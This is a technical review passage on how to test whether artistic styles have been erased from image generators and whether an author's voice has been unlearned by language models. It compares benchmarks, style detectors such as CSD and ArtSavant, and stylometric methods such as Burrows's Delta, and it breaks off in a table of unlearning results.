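The results for styles and objects differed so widely that an average over both would be a poor measure of either. When the target was a style, ESD removed it from 98.6% of pictures, and the classifier still recognised 81.0% of pictures in other styles and 94.0% of objects. When the target was an object, ESD removed it from 92.2% of pictures, but the classifier recognised only 55.8% of other objects and 44.2% of styles. Another method, Forget-Me-Not, removed styles from 88.5% of pictures but objects from only 45.6%.

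ESD did badly when the target was a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. After the edit, the model produced other subjects in the same style only 4.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also removed six styles one after another and found that later removals partly brought back styles removed earlier.

Moon and colleagues left objects out of their benchmark, arguing that few people would want to remove something as general as a car. Their 33 concepts are ten artists' styles, ten celebrities, ten fictional characters and three kinds of unsafe content. They score methods on six dimensions: removal of the target without loss of picture quality, agreement between pictures and prompts, preservation of closely related concepts, resistance to prompts in other languages, resistance to adversarial prompts, and the amount of computation required.

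No method was best on all six. Receler removed styles most thoroughly, leaving the target in 3.8% of pictures, compared with 63.8% before editing. But it cut how often the model produced closely related concepts from 69.8% to 33.7%. UCE kept that rate at 69.6% but left the target style in 36.3% of pictures. It did better with celebrities, leaving them in only 0.1%. Averaged over all categories, UCE came sixth of seven at removing the target, yet it had the best average rank across the benchmark.

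If the detector's error rates for movements also hold for painters, false alarms alone would explain Receler's 3.8%, and UCE's true rate would be about 41% rather than the measured 36.3%.

### One method, three scores

EMMA, the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, covers 206 concepts, including the styles of 40 artists. Several erasure methods appear in all three benchmarks. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector still finds the target style when the prompt names it.

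| Model | UnlearnCanvas | EMMA | Holistic Unlearning Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | about 98% | 67.8% | 63.8% |
| ESD | 1.4% | 1.7% | 9.8% |
| UCE | 1.6% | 4.7% | 36.3% |
| Concept ablation | 39.2% | 13.6% | 41.3% |
| MACE | not tested | 3.6% | 19.6% |

Before erasure, the style appears at similar rates on EMMA and the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB), but UCE leaves almost eight times as much of it on HUB as on EMMA. EMMA puts the artist's name in a short template, while HUB uses about 10,000 varied prompts per concept, written by a language model. An edit that works on a short phrase may fail when the name appears in a longer description of a scene. The benchmarks also use different detectors, so the table doesn't show what caused the gap.

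Results for control styles also differed between the benchmarks. ESD preserved most control styles on UnlearnCanvas but lost more than half on EMMA, where MACE lost few (recognition fell from 67.5% to 62.4%). EMMA's painters probably resemble one another more than UnlearnCanvas's Fotor styles do, so removing one is more likely to harm another. On EMMA, the damage was greater for painters similar to the erased one, though less so with MACE (58.1% recognised) than with ESD.

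### Prompts that leave out the name

EMMA's indirect prompts use five short and five long descriptions of each style, all written by ChatGPT. Wei and colleagues showed a sample of these descriptions to four people, who picked the right artist from five options 80% of the time. But even with the short descriptions, the classifier found the right style in only 18.6% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures.

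When the starting rate is this low, the percentage reduction is more informative. When the prompt named the artist, MACE cut the rate from 67.8% to 3.6%, a 95% reduction. For short descriptions, it cut the rate from 18.6% to 11.6%, a reduction of only 38%. ESD's reductions were 97% for names and 65% for short descriptions. MACE, which did the least harm to the control styles, seems to have acted mainly on the name. Some of the remaining 11.6% may be false positives caused by the subjects in the descriptions.

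### The same few artists

Most papers that introduce an erasure method test far fewer styles than these benchmarks do. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) removes only Van Gogh's style. *TEA* and *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* both use Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan. The latter lists ten suitable artists and says it chose these two for their distinctive visual signatures and frequent use in earlier benchmarks. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) tests Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) is an exception, with a style benchmark of 100 concepts to erase and 100 to retain.

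Famous artists with distinctive styles are the easiest cases for a detector. Success with Van Gogh may not carry over to an illustrator with a few hundred pictures in the training data. CLIP may have only a weak association between her name and her style, in which case her score would have been low before anyone edited the model.

Even papers that all test erasure of Van Gogh's style are hard to compare because they use different measures. *TEA* uses LPIPS, and *Beyond Text Prompts* uses attack success rates. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses DINO and AugCLIP, though it also includes a test on UnlearnCanvas. *eval-unlearn* (2026) addresses this problem with nine standard metrics, a common base model and a public leaderboard.

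The image models are mostly old as well. Five of these 2026 papers use Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, for all or much of their testing. Two of the five also test newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in *TEA* and FLUX in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. The method that *TEA* introduces changed McKernan's pictures the most on the older model, but a rival method changed them slightly more on the newer one.

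Both newer families first appeared in 2024. They process text and images in shared layers, so they lack the separate cross-attention layers that many erasure methods edit, and a good result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is weak evidence that a method will work on them. Newer models also tend to follow long descriptions better, so prompts that seldom produced a style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 could be a much harder test for an edited version of FLUX.

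## Attribution tests for artistic style in pictures

Attribution methods identify the artist whose genuine works a picture most resembles. Most of their designers wanted to help artists show that a model imitates their style, but testers can also use the methods to check a claim that a style has been removed from a model. A tester asks the edited model for pictures in the artist's style and counts how many the method attributes to that artist.

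### Contrastive Style Descriptors

Somepalli and colleagues introduced Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), which convert a picture into a style embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures in similar styles. Part of the training uses a common technique in which a network learns to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of one picture, and so to ignore whatever the alterations change. Developers of object recognisers usually change the colours or add blur, which teaches the network to ignore much of what makes up a style. Somepalli and colleagues used only flips, rotations and resizing, which leave colour and brushwork intact.

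This doesn't teach the network that two different Monets belong together. For that, Somepalli and colleagues collected 511,921 pictures from the web whose captions contained at least one of 3,840 tags, which name artists, movements and media. For two pictures i and j that share a tag, training minimises

−log[exp(s_ij/τ) / Σₖ exp(s_ik/τ)]

where s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, k runs over the other pictures in the training batch, and τ is a constant, set to 0.1. The value is small when picture i is much closer to j than to the rest of the batch. The network starts out as a copy of CLIP. In tests of a smaller version, neither kind of training by itself beat plain CLIP at making the single closest match a picture by the same artist, but the two together did.

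To score a generated picture, the tester averages the embeddings of an artist's paintings into a prototype and takes its dot product with the picture's embedding. On WikiArt, with 1,119 artists, the painting that CSD placed closest to a given one was by the same artist 64.56% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP and 0.09% for guessing. Many of CSD's errors are understandable, such as confusing Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted many landscapes, or Picasso with his fellow cubist Georges Braque.

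These errors can make a style look removed when it isn't. An attribution test identifies the nearest artist, and a picture can clearly show one artist's style while being slightly nearer to another's. If an edited model's "Monets" now come out closest to Sisley, the test will count them as successful removals, though a client who wanted a Monet might be satisfied with them.

### The 0.5 and 0.8 cutoffs

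A tester can avoid this problem by ignoring other artists and measuring only similarity to the target's prototype. Somepalli and colleagues suggest cutoffs for this, 0.5 for absence and 0.8 for presence, but they chose them by inspection and call them a hypothesis. Greg Rutkowski's low score in Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training data reportedly excluded his work, is some evidence for the cutoffs. But they have no published error rates, and there is little reason to expect the same numbers to suit every artist. If a painter worked in several styles, the prototype averages them and may resemble none, so some of the painter's own canvases could score below 0.8. Before relying on the cutoffs, a tester should score genuine paintings by the target that were not used to build the prototype, along with some by the target's closest contemporaries.

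Other researchers have used CSD with different cutoffs. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), a study of where image models store concepts, counts a style as removed when a CSD distance between generated pictures exceeds 0.82. At that distance, the intervention has about as much effect as leaving the artist out of the prompt. This baseline makes the cutoff better justified than one chosen by inspection, but 0.82 can't be compared with 0.5 or 0.8, which are cutoffs for similarity to real paintings.

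CSD can also measure damage to control styles if the tester compares pictures made before and after an edit. Zhang and colleagues did this in their work on style purification, using 24 other concepts per target, with eight near the target, eight at a middle distance and eight far from it. They combined the CSD distance with measures of changed content. When the target was an artist's style, the near concepts accounted for 34.5% of the damage and the far ones for 32.5%. For objects, the shares were 39.4% and 29.4%. A tester who checks only painters similar to Van Gogh may therefore miss much of the harm. For the target itself, however, a before-and-after distance has the same weakness as LPIPS, because any thorough redrawing of the picture could increase it.

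### Real paintings and generated pictures

CSD was trained on human artworks and is much less accurate on generated ones. When Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a painting in the style of" an artist, the closest match in their collection had the right artist's name in its caption only 24.5% of the time. When they added a dog to the prompt, this fell to 4.9%. Some of these misses aren't CSD errors, since captions often omit the artist and Stable Diffusion sometimes doesn't produce the requested style.

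Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*. They generated 1.95 million pictures from prompts that included the names of 110 artists, then tried to recover the name from each picture. Simple prompts asked for a subject in an artist's style, while complex prompts came from real users and often included other stylistic instructions. The table shows how often three methods picked the right name from 100 candidates by comparing a picture with each artist's prototype.

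| Method | Learned style from | Simple prompts | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captioned web images | 38.3% | 15.1% |
| CSD | Human artworks | 48.1% | 19.7% |
| Prototypical network | Generated pictures | 87.0% | 43.2% |

The prototypical network is a version of CLIP that Su and colleagues trained to place generated pictures near the prototype of the artist named in the prompt. Its advantage may not carry over to an edited model, because training on pictures from one image generator didn't improve its accuracy on pictures from another. It may have learned to recognize how a particular model responds to "Van Gogh", including features that have little to do with Van Gogh. If an edited model lost those features but kept the style, the network's results would wrongly suggest that the style was gone. CSD doesn't depend on the original model's pictures in this way. It also did well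 on ten artists whose names were absent from its training captions, identifying the artist for 92.0% of simple prompts, compared with 87.0% for the network. Choosing among ten artists is far easier than choosing among 100, however.

When any of these methods fails to detect a style, the result is ambiguous. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) points out that when CLIP fails to recognise the style named in a prompt, either CLIP or the image generator may have failed. In an erasure test, either failure looks like successful removal. The problem is worse with newer models. Su and colleagues found that an artist's name often had little or no effect on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, even with simple prompts. A test that relied on names would therefore count many artists as removed from such a model even if its weights had not changed.

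### Style as a signature over many works

*Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* defines a style as a set of elements that recur together across an artist's works, so its tool, ArtSavant, evaluates sets of pictures. Its reference set contains about 91,000 WikiArt works by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works. ArtSavant has two parts, DeepMatch and TagMatch.

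DeepMatch is a small neural network that takes CLIP embeddings as input and assigns each picture to one of the 372 artists. It attributes a set of pictures to an artist if at least half of them are assigned to that artist, and otherwise to nobody. On paintings held out of its training, it classified 72.8% of individual pictures correctly and recognised 89.3% of the artists from their sets. Voting helps because the errors for most artists are spread across many other artists. Most of the artists it failed to recognise had styles very similar to another artist's. For example, it couldn't reliably distinguish Jamie Wyeth from his father Andrew.

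TagMatch is less accurate but shows the basis for each attribution. It uses CLIP to label each picture with terms from a list of 260, such as "impasto technique" or "dark brown colors". Any one label applies to many artists, so TagMatch looks for combinations that recur in at least three of an artist's works and that few other artists share. It then attributes a new set of pictures to the artist with whom the set shares the rarest combinations. For Canaletto, one combination was repetitive composition, buildings and dark brown colors, which none of the other 371 artists had. TagMatch ranked the right artist first for 61.6% of the held-out sets and among the first five for 82.5%.

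The readable labels would let an artist or a judge see what an edited model still has in common with the target. But when three people checked each of 1,000 labels, a majority rejected 17%, and all three agreed on only about half.

The researchers measured copying by giving three image models the titles of real paintings and the artists' names. On average, DeepMatch attributed the generated set of pictures to the intended artist for 20.2% of the 372 artists. For sixteen of them, including Van Gogh, Monet and the living painter Jacek Yerka, it correctly attributed at least 75% of the pictures. TagMatch ranked the intended artist first for between 7% and 13% of artists, depending on the model.

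The researchers conclude that most of these artists are not at high risk of copying through simple prompts. That may be too reassuring, because nobody knows how many of the pictures DeepMatch missed would look like the artist's work to a person. The figure is a bigger problem for removal claims, because about 80% of these artists would pass the test on the original, unedited models.

### How a majority vote hides a style

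The majority rule suits its original purpose, which is to decide whether a body of work as a whole belongs to an artist. As a test of removal, it can easily pass a model that still produces the style in most of its pictures. Suppose 60% of an edited model's pictures carry the target style and DeepMatch detects 72.8% of those, its accuracy on real paintings. It then attributes 0.60 × 0.728, or 43.7%, of all the pictures to the artist. This is below half, so the tool reports no match.

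At this catch rate, the rule is likely to flag a set only if more than 68% of its pictures show the style. False alarms would lower this figure slightly. Even above that threshold, a small set can go unflagged by chance. If 75% of the pictures show the style, about a quarter of sets of thirty will still fall short of the majority needed to flag them.

The catch rate is probably lower for generated pictures, as it is for CSD. If it falls below half, a model can produce the style every time and still pass the test.

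ArtSavant also reports the share of pictures that DeepMatch attributes to the artist, which is much more informative than the verdict. For Canaletto, the share was 70.34% for one unedited model. An edit that reduced it to 45% would change the verdict from a match to no match, even though the model would still produce many pictures in Canaletto's style. A tester should report the share before and after the edit, and can correct both figures for the detector's errors if the error rates come from suitable pictures.

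### Comparison with human imitators

Even an unedited model might resemble an artist no more than some human painters do. ArtSavant's researchers therefore propose a stricter standard, *unprecedented similarity*, under which a model copies an artist only if its pictures are at least as similar to the artist's as any other human's are. Their test of this standard has several steps:

1. For a target artist, find the rival whose paintings DeepMatch most often mistakes for the target's.
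2. Remove the rival from the list and retrain DeepMatch on the remaining 371 artists.
3. Run the rival's paintings through it and record the share that it attributes to the target.
4. Compare this share with the share for the generated pictures.

The second step is necessary because DeepMatch would otherwise assign most of the rival's paintings to the rival. It attributed most of the rival's works to the target in only three cases. Whenever it had flagged a model's pictures as copies, it had attributed a larger share of them to the target than of the rival's works.

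A removal claim would instead require DeepMatch to attribute the edited model's pictures to the target artist no more often than it does the paintings of the closest human rival. If it attributes 30% of the rival's paintings and 25% of the model's pictures to the target, the remaining resemblance is within what human artists already produce. This gives the tester a justified threshold, much like the comparison of Kelly McKernan with Kirbi Fagan in the study by Gandikota and colleagues. It would also detect some cases that the majority rule misses, since a share of 43.7% falls short of a majority but exceeds almost any rival's.

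The standard depends on who is in the reference set, though. If it lacks the artist's closest imitators, the human share will be too low and the edited model will look worse than it is. Adding a devoted imitator raises the share, so a model that has lost almost none of the style could pass. Paintings by people also may not be a fair comparison for generated pictures if the classifier recognises the paintings more easily.

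### One artist at a time

One-class verification judges a picture without a list of other candidate artists. *StyleSentinel* (Chen, Wang and Lu, 2026) fits a sphere around the embeddings of one artist's works and counts a picture as that artist's style only if its embedding falls inside. The method can test a single picture, and unlike the benchmark classifiers, it doesn't have to assign some other artist to a picture that matches nobody.

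Chen and colleagues first enlarge the artist's portfolio. For each painting, one model writes a caption, and another paints that caption again with the original as its guide to style. A network then extracts features at three levels of abstraction, from fine texture to overall arrangement, and learns how much weight to give each level. Writing d for a picture's distance from the centre of the sphere, training minimises √(d² + 1) − 1 for the artist's works, which pulls them inwards. For other pictures, it minimises

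−log[1 − exp(−β(√(d² + 1) − 1))]

which is large near the centre and shrinks towards zero far away, so it pushes them out. The constant β, set to 0.3, controls how far the push extends. The other pictures come from WikiArt, so the method still needs work by other artists during training. Chen and colleagues finally choose the sphere's radius using a separate set of pictures.

StyleSentinel detected between 92.5% and 95.3% of imitations of WikiArt artists made by image models fine-tuned to mimic them, with the cutoff set so that 1% of unrelated pictures were wrongly flagged. An earlier method, ArtistAuditor, detected between 60.1% and 68.1%. StyleSentinel's rate fell to about 80% when the imitating model and the verifier were trained on different works, which suggests that some of its success came from recognising particular paintings.

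An edited model is harder to test than one fine-tuned to imitate an artist. Fine-tuning on an artist's works produces strong imitations, but incomplete erasure may leave faint ones near the edge of the sphere, and Chen and colleagues did not test erased models. The method also caught a smaller share of imitations when their colours were changed, so an edit that altered Van Gogh's palette but kept his brushwork might pass the test. The false-alarm rate comes from unrelated styles and could be much higher for painters close to the target, whose works are most likely to fall inside the sphere by mistake.

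### Subject matter

All these methods learn style from artists' names, and artists differ in what they paint as well as how. Somepalli and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of style rests entirely on attribution to artists. They argue that CSD mostly captures style, because an artist's score for open-ended prompts closely tracks the score when the prompt asks for a woman. But women are a common subject in painting. With dogs, which few of the artists painted, scores fell most for artists whose own works resemble one another, such as Fra Angelico, who mainly painted religious scenes. This could be because the model can't carry his style over to a dog or because CSD partly relies on religious subject matter, and the scores can't distinguish between the two.

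Memorised paintings make the tests' reliance on subjects a bigger problem. When asked for a painting in Warhol's style, Stable Diffusion 2.1 always produced a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*. An edit that removed only this image could sharply lower the CSD score for open-ended prompts, even if the model could still paint a teapot in Warhol's style. TagMatch relies on subjects explicitly, since its labels include boats, streets and female figures.

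A tester can reduce the problem by asking for subjects that the artist never painted, and by generating each picture again with the same prompt and random seed but without the artist's name. The difference between the two pictures' scores then mostly reflects the effect of the name. Su and colleagues similarly used the same prompts for every artist when building their dataset.

Newer methods try to separate style from subject more cleanly. *IntroStyle* (Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos, 2024) and *DiffSim* (2024) compare pictures using the internal features of a diffusion model, with no additional training. Testers should take these features from an unedited model, because editing a model may change how it represents the style. *SCFlow* (2025) trains a model to split a picture into style and content. According to *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026), SCFlow's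 style embeddings still contain traces of objects, for example in ink paintings. The 2026 method appears to leave fewer traces, but the evidence for this is example pictures. Neither method has an established cutoff for deciding that a style is absent.

### Artists with few reference works

The styles of the artists most likely to ask for removal are often the hardest to test for. ArtSavant includes only artists with at least 100 works on WikiArt, which excludes most working illustrators. A children's book illustrator can add her own portfolio and retrain DeepMatch within minutes, but if nobody else in the reference set works in her genre, DeepMatch may mistake features common to the genre for her style. A model that could no longer produce her style but could still produce ordinary children's book illustrations would then fail the test.

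Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, assembled a broader collection covering 2,785 artists with at least 30 works each, including game illustrators and children's book artists. Their system, ArtBulb, groups pictures by style instead of training a classifier on a fixed list, so it can take in new styles without retraining. It agreed with experts' copyright judgments about AI-generated pictures 86% of the time, compared with 80% for ArtSavant and 77% for CSD after retraining on the same data. Most of the gain came from having GPT-4o interpret the groups, since the grouping method alone scored 81%. The experts judged whether pictures infringed copyright or deserved copyright protection themselves, rather than whether they showed a particular artist's style.

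Another remedy for a small portfolio is to add generated imitations. In *Enhancing Authorship Attribution with Synthetic Paintings* (2026), classifiers trained on a mixture of real and synthetic paintings beat those trained on real ones alone. Training only on synthetic paintings gave the worst results on real ones, but how much worse varied greatly between artists. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen painting by the artist above one by somebody else, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one artist the AUC was 0.99 with synthetic training, while for another it fell from 0.96 to 0.54. An illustrator using this method needs a model that imitates her well. If the only one available is the original version of the model under test, the detector may learn that model's imitation of her style instead of her own style.

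## Stylometry and an author's voice in language models

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. Scholars use it mainly to decide who wrote a disputed text. They assume that every writer has stable, largely unconscious habits that show unless the writer deliberately disguises them. Many of these habits concern words such as "the", "and" and "but", which are common whatever the subject. A tester can apply the same methods to a language model that has supposedly lost a novelist's voice by treating the model's imitations as texts of disputed authorship.

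### Burrows's Delta

The best-known measure is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows proposed in 2002. It compares how often two texts use the most common words in a collection. Since "the" is far more frequent than "but", raw differences in frequency would mostly reflect "the", so Burrows standardised them. For each word, one subtracts its mean frequency in the collection and divides by σ, the standard deviation, which measures how much the texts differ in their use of that word. The result is a z-score. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores over n words, as Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, set out:

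Δ = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(text 1) − zᵢ(text 2)|

The following example uses three words and invented frequencies per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Mean | σ | Target author | Model's imitation | Another author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 6 | 54 (−1) | 63 (0.5) | 57 (−0.5) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 40 (2) | 35 (1) | 35 (1) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 7 (2) | 5 (0) | 6 (1) |

The imitation's z-scores differ from the target author's by 1.5, 1 and 2, so its Delta is 1.5. The other author's differ by 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives a Delta of 0.83. The other author wasn't imitating the target but is still closer to it than the model is, so these three words show no sign of the target's voice in the imitation. The gap of two per thousand in "but" adds more to Delta than the gap of nine per thousand in "the", because texts in this collection differ little in their use of "but".

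Scholars normally calculate Delta from hundreds of words, and the formula has many variants. Cosine Delta, for example, measures the angle between two lists of z-scores. It did consistently well when Pronin and Kazartsev grouped novels in English, French and German by author, though earlier comparisons found no variant that was best for every collection. Because Delta is a sum, a tester can see how much each word contributes to it, and so check whether an edited model still uses "and" unusually often, as the target does. But no particular value of Delta means that a voice is absent, since the value depends on the collection and the list of words.

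### Verification and impostors

Choosing the candidate with the smallest Delta has the same weakness as attributing pictures, since some candidate is always nearest. Authorship verification instead addresses whether one person wrote two given texts. The impostors method, which Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter introduced, does this with the help of texts by other people, the impostors:

1. Pick a random half of the features, such as half of the common words.
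2. Using only those features, check whether the disputed text is closer to the known author's text than to any impostor's.
3. Repeat this many times with different random halves, and record the share of rounds that the known author wins.

A high share suggests that the known author wrote the disputed text. The repetition reduces the risk of a match that depends on a few words, because many of the random halves will leave those words out.

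In a removal test, the edited model's imitation replaces the disputed text. With twenty impostors who resemble the imitation as much as the target author does, the target should win about one round in 21, or 5%. A much higher share is evidence that the voice survives, provided the impostors are well chosen. If the target is a Victorian novelist and the impostors are modern journalists, almost any imitation of Victorian prose will seem to be the target's work. The impostors should also be human, because a model's outputs tend to resemble one another. If some of the edited model's ordinary prose were among the impostors, it could win nearly every round even when the imitation is good.

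### Measuring style by prediction

A language model's loss on a text is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) used loss to identify the authors of books, a method they call predictive comparison. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model trained on 643,041 tokens of its author's work, with one book held out, until the loss reached 3.0. They then measured every model's loss on the held-out books and attributed each book to the author whose model had the lowest loss. Every attribution was correct across ten repetitions with different random samples.

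The researchers trained new models on altered texts to find out which words mattered. Models trained on only content words, with function words such as "the" and "of" replaced by a placeholder, still learned author-specific patterns for six of the eight authors. Models trained on only function words did so for five, and those trained on only parts of speech did so for three. All three versions separated authors less well than the full text.

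A tester could train a separate language model on each author's books, including the target's, then see which model has the lowest loss on the edited model's imitations. A low loss from the target's model is not enough by itself, because generated prose is often predictable and may get a low loss from every model. The method requires several novels' worth of text from each author.

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, need only one sample from each author. A language model first rewrites two texts in a neutral style. A model then receives the neutral and original versions of text 1, followed by the neutral version of text 2, and they measure how much probability it gives to the original wording of text 2. If the style of text 1 helps the model to predict that wording, the score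 is high. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so in one version they subtract the highest score that any text from a comparison set produces in place of text 1:

score(text 2 given text 1) − highest score(text 2 given a comparison text)

A positive result means the author's sample helped more than any comparison text did, which is close to the logic of the impostors method. The best version had an average F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and false matches, of 74.9% over eleven sets of verification tasks. It scored 84.6% on one set of fan fiction but only 68% to 69% on two sets of Reddit posts where topic gave little help. Because errors are this frequent, a tester would need many imitations to learn much about an edited model.

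### Topic mistaken for style

Those lower scores reflect a general problem. People tend to write repeatedly about the same things, so a detector trained to recognise an author may learn the author's subjects. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models imitate 400 ordinary writers of emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts. As a control, they gave four models only a summary of what to write, with no sample of the author's prose. An attribution model still placed the right journalist among its top five candidates out of fifty for 84% to 88% of the news articles, compared with 10% by chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlapping content, which fits with journalists' tendency to cover distinct topics. For blogs, the rate was only 16% to 20%.

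A removal test that used this detector could raise a false alarm whenever an edited model wrote about a journalist's usual beat. It could also wrongly pass a model that can still produce an author's voice. For example, a detector that identifies Herman Melville partly by mentions of ships may miss his voice in a story about an office.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to make style embeddings for text less dependent on topic. Developers usually train these embeddings to place texts by one author close together, which also rewards recognising the author's subjects. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Wegmann and colleagues instead trained on two utterances by one person from different conversations and a third by somebody else from the same conversation as the first. The network must match the two utterances by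 the same person, even though the first and third share a topic. The resulting embeddings represented style more independently of content than embeddings trained without this control.

It may be impossible to separate style from topic completely, because vocabulary belongs to both. The models that Stropkay and colleagues trained on content words alone could have been recognising Melville's ships or his taste in adjectives. But the models they trained on the Oz books of L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson also correctly attributed a book by each writer set outside Oz, which suggests that they had learned more than subject matter. Masking content words removes much of the topic but also part of the voice. Some topic may still remain, since Miralles-González and colleagues cite a study in which many supposedly topic-neutral features correlated with topic.

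As with pictures, a tester can reduce the problem by asking the model for text on subjects the author never covered and choosing impostors who wrote about those subjects.

### How much text a test needs

Word counts are unreliable in short texts. In the invented example, "but" appears five times per 1,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of one across the collection. In a single 1,000-word imitation, chance alone would change the count by about √5, or 2.2, which is more than twice that standard deviation. For a text of N thousand words, the chance variation in the rate is about √(5/N) per thousand, so it falls to 0.5 only at 20,000 words.

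Averaging over many words reduces noise. Learned embeddings also draw on other features, so they can work with much less text. Wang and colleagues trained verification models that were right about 88% to 91% of the time on human texts, which were typically a few hundred words long.

A tester can generate as much text as they want from an edited model, and forty 500-word imitations give 20,000 words. But if a quarter of the passages have the target author's voice, pooling them with the rest will dilute it, much as a majority vote over pictures can hide a style that appears in many of them. It is therefore best to score each passage individually as well. The amount of genuine text is more limiting, especially for a writer who has published only a few essays.

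### What unedited models can imitate

As with pictures, the edited model's imitations should be no closer to the target author's writing than other people's writing is. To check this, a tester has to know how close the author's own texts are to one another, and how close other people's texts and the original model's imitations are to the author's.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, measured all three for Amazon reviewers, though without editing any model. They compared reviews using an embedding and chose the distance cutoff, 0.265, that best separated pairs by the same author from pairs by different authors. They then selected 100 reviewers with especially consistent styles. Each of six models received three reviews by one of these people, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new review of 600 to 900 words about a kind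 of product the samples did not cover.

| Comparison | Mean distance | Share of imitations below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews by one author | 0.197 | – |
| Two reviews by different authors | 0.371 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| Four other models | 0.43 to 0.49 | 0% to 1.5% |

Five of the six models wrote, on average, less like the author they were imitating than another reviewer would. Those five would satisfy the rule without any edit, so a tester needs the original model's score. These models were available in January 2026, and later ones may imitate ordinary writers better.

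Gemini's result owed much to copying. Depending on the prompt, its reviews contained 690 to 743 sentences that exactly matched its samples, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same people. Telling it not to copy made little difference. A removal test should therefore measure copying separately, because an edit that only stopped a model from repeating sentences could lower its similarity score without affecting its ability to imitate the author. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) averages the accuracy of six attribution classifiers and separately measures overlap with the author's texts.

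A test needs several detectors because they can disagree widely. When Wang and colleagues gave three language models five samples of a blogger's writing, verification models accepted only 19% of the imitations as the blogger's work. Attribution models ranked the right blogger among the top five of 100 for 44% of the imitations. A third method, based on counts of stylistic features, placed 83% of them closer to the blogger's profile than to other bloggers' profiles. A tester who used only the verification models would conclude that the unedited language models could barely imitate the bloggers.

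Some of the disagreement may arise because models have habits of their own. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers that could tell human reviews from the six models' reviews about 87% of the time. An imitation could combine an author's habits with the model's and still be far from anything the author wrote. To detect this, a tester can compare imitations of two authors. Suppose a model's imitations of Austen are at a distance of 0.45 from Austen and 0.52 from Dickens, and its imitations of Dickens are at 0.45 from Dickens and 0.52 from Austen. None of them would pass as genuine, but the model still writes differently for each author. The prompts must use the same subjects for both authors, or the difference could come from the topic.

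Both studies put samples of the writing in the prompt, so neither tested what the models had already learned about these writers. To test an edited model, the tester should instead give the author's name or a description. The original model had probably learned nothing about how an ordinary reviewer writes, so novelists with large bodies of published work are more plausible targets. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write sentences in the voices of Dickens, Austen, Twain and others. A detector trained on genuine sentences found each novelist's distinctive patterns in the results.

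### Unlearning Dutch literary works

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning reduces stylistic similarity to literary works. They took passages by eleven Dutch authors, published before 1900, and used language models to translate them into modern Dutch and English. They also generated prompts that described the scene in each passage and asked for it in the style of the work or author. This gave about 500 prompts, each paired with a passage of 200 to 800 tokens. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on these pairs, separately for each language, and then tried to make it unlearn roughly 130 of them.

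The unlearning method, Negative Preference Optimisation, treats each passage to be forgotten as an answer the model should avoid, and trains it to make that answer less probable. A penalty discourages changes in the model's behaviour on the works it should keep, which serve as controls.

To measure similarity, Scharrenberg and Sun built PSALM, a set of ten evaluators based on EU copyright law. Six score similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scene sequence and world-building. The other four deal with parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements of a genre. In each evaluator, a judge model, GPT-5-nano, compares the output with the original passage on several points and then gives an overall verdict. For writing style, the points are vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical patterns, organisation and tone. The verdict is scored 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, from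 clearly different to identical or near-identical.

The table gives the ranges across the English and Dutch models.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and voice, forgotten works | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.97 to 1.00 | roughly 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Exact copies, forgotten works | near 0% | 90% to 100% | 0% |
| Style and voice, retained works | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

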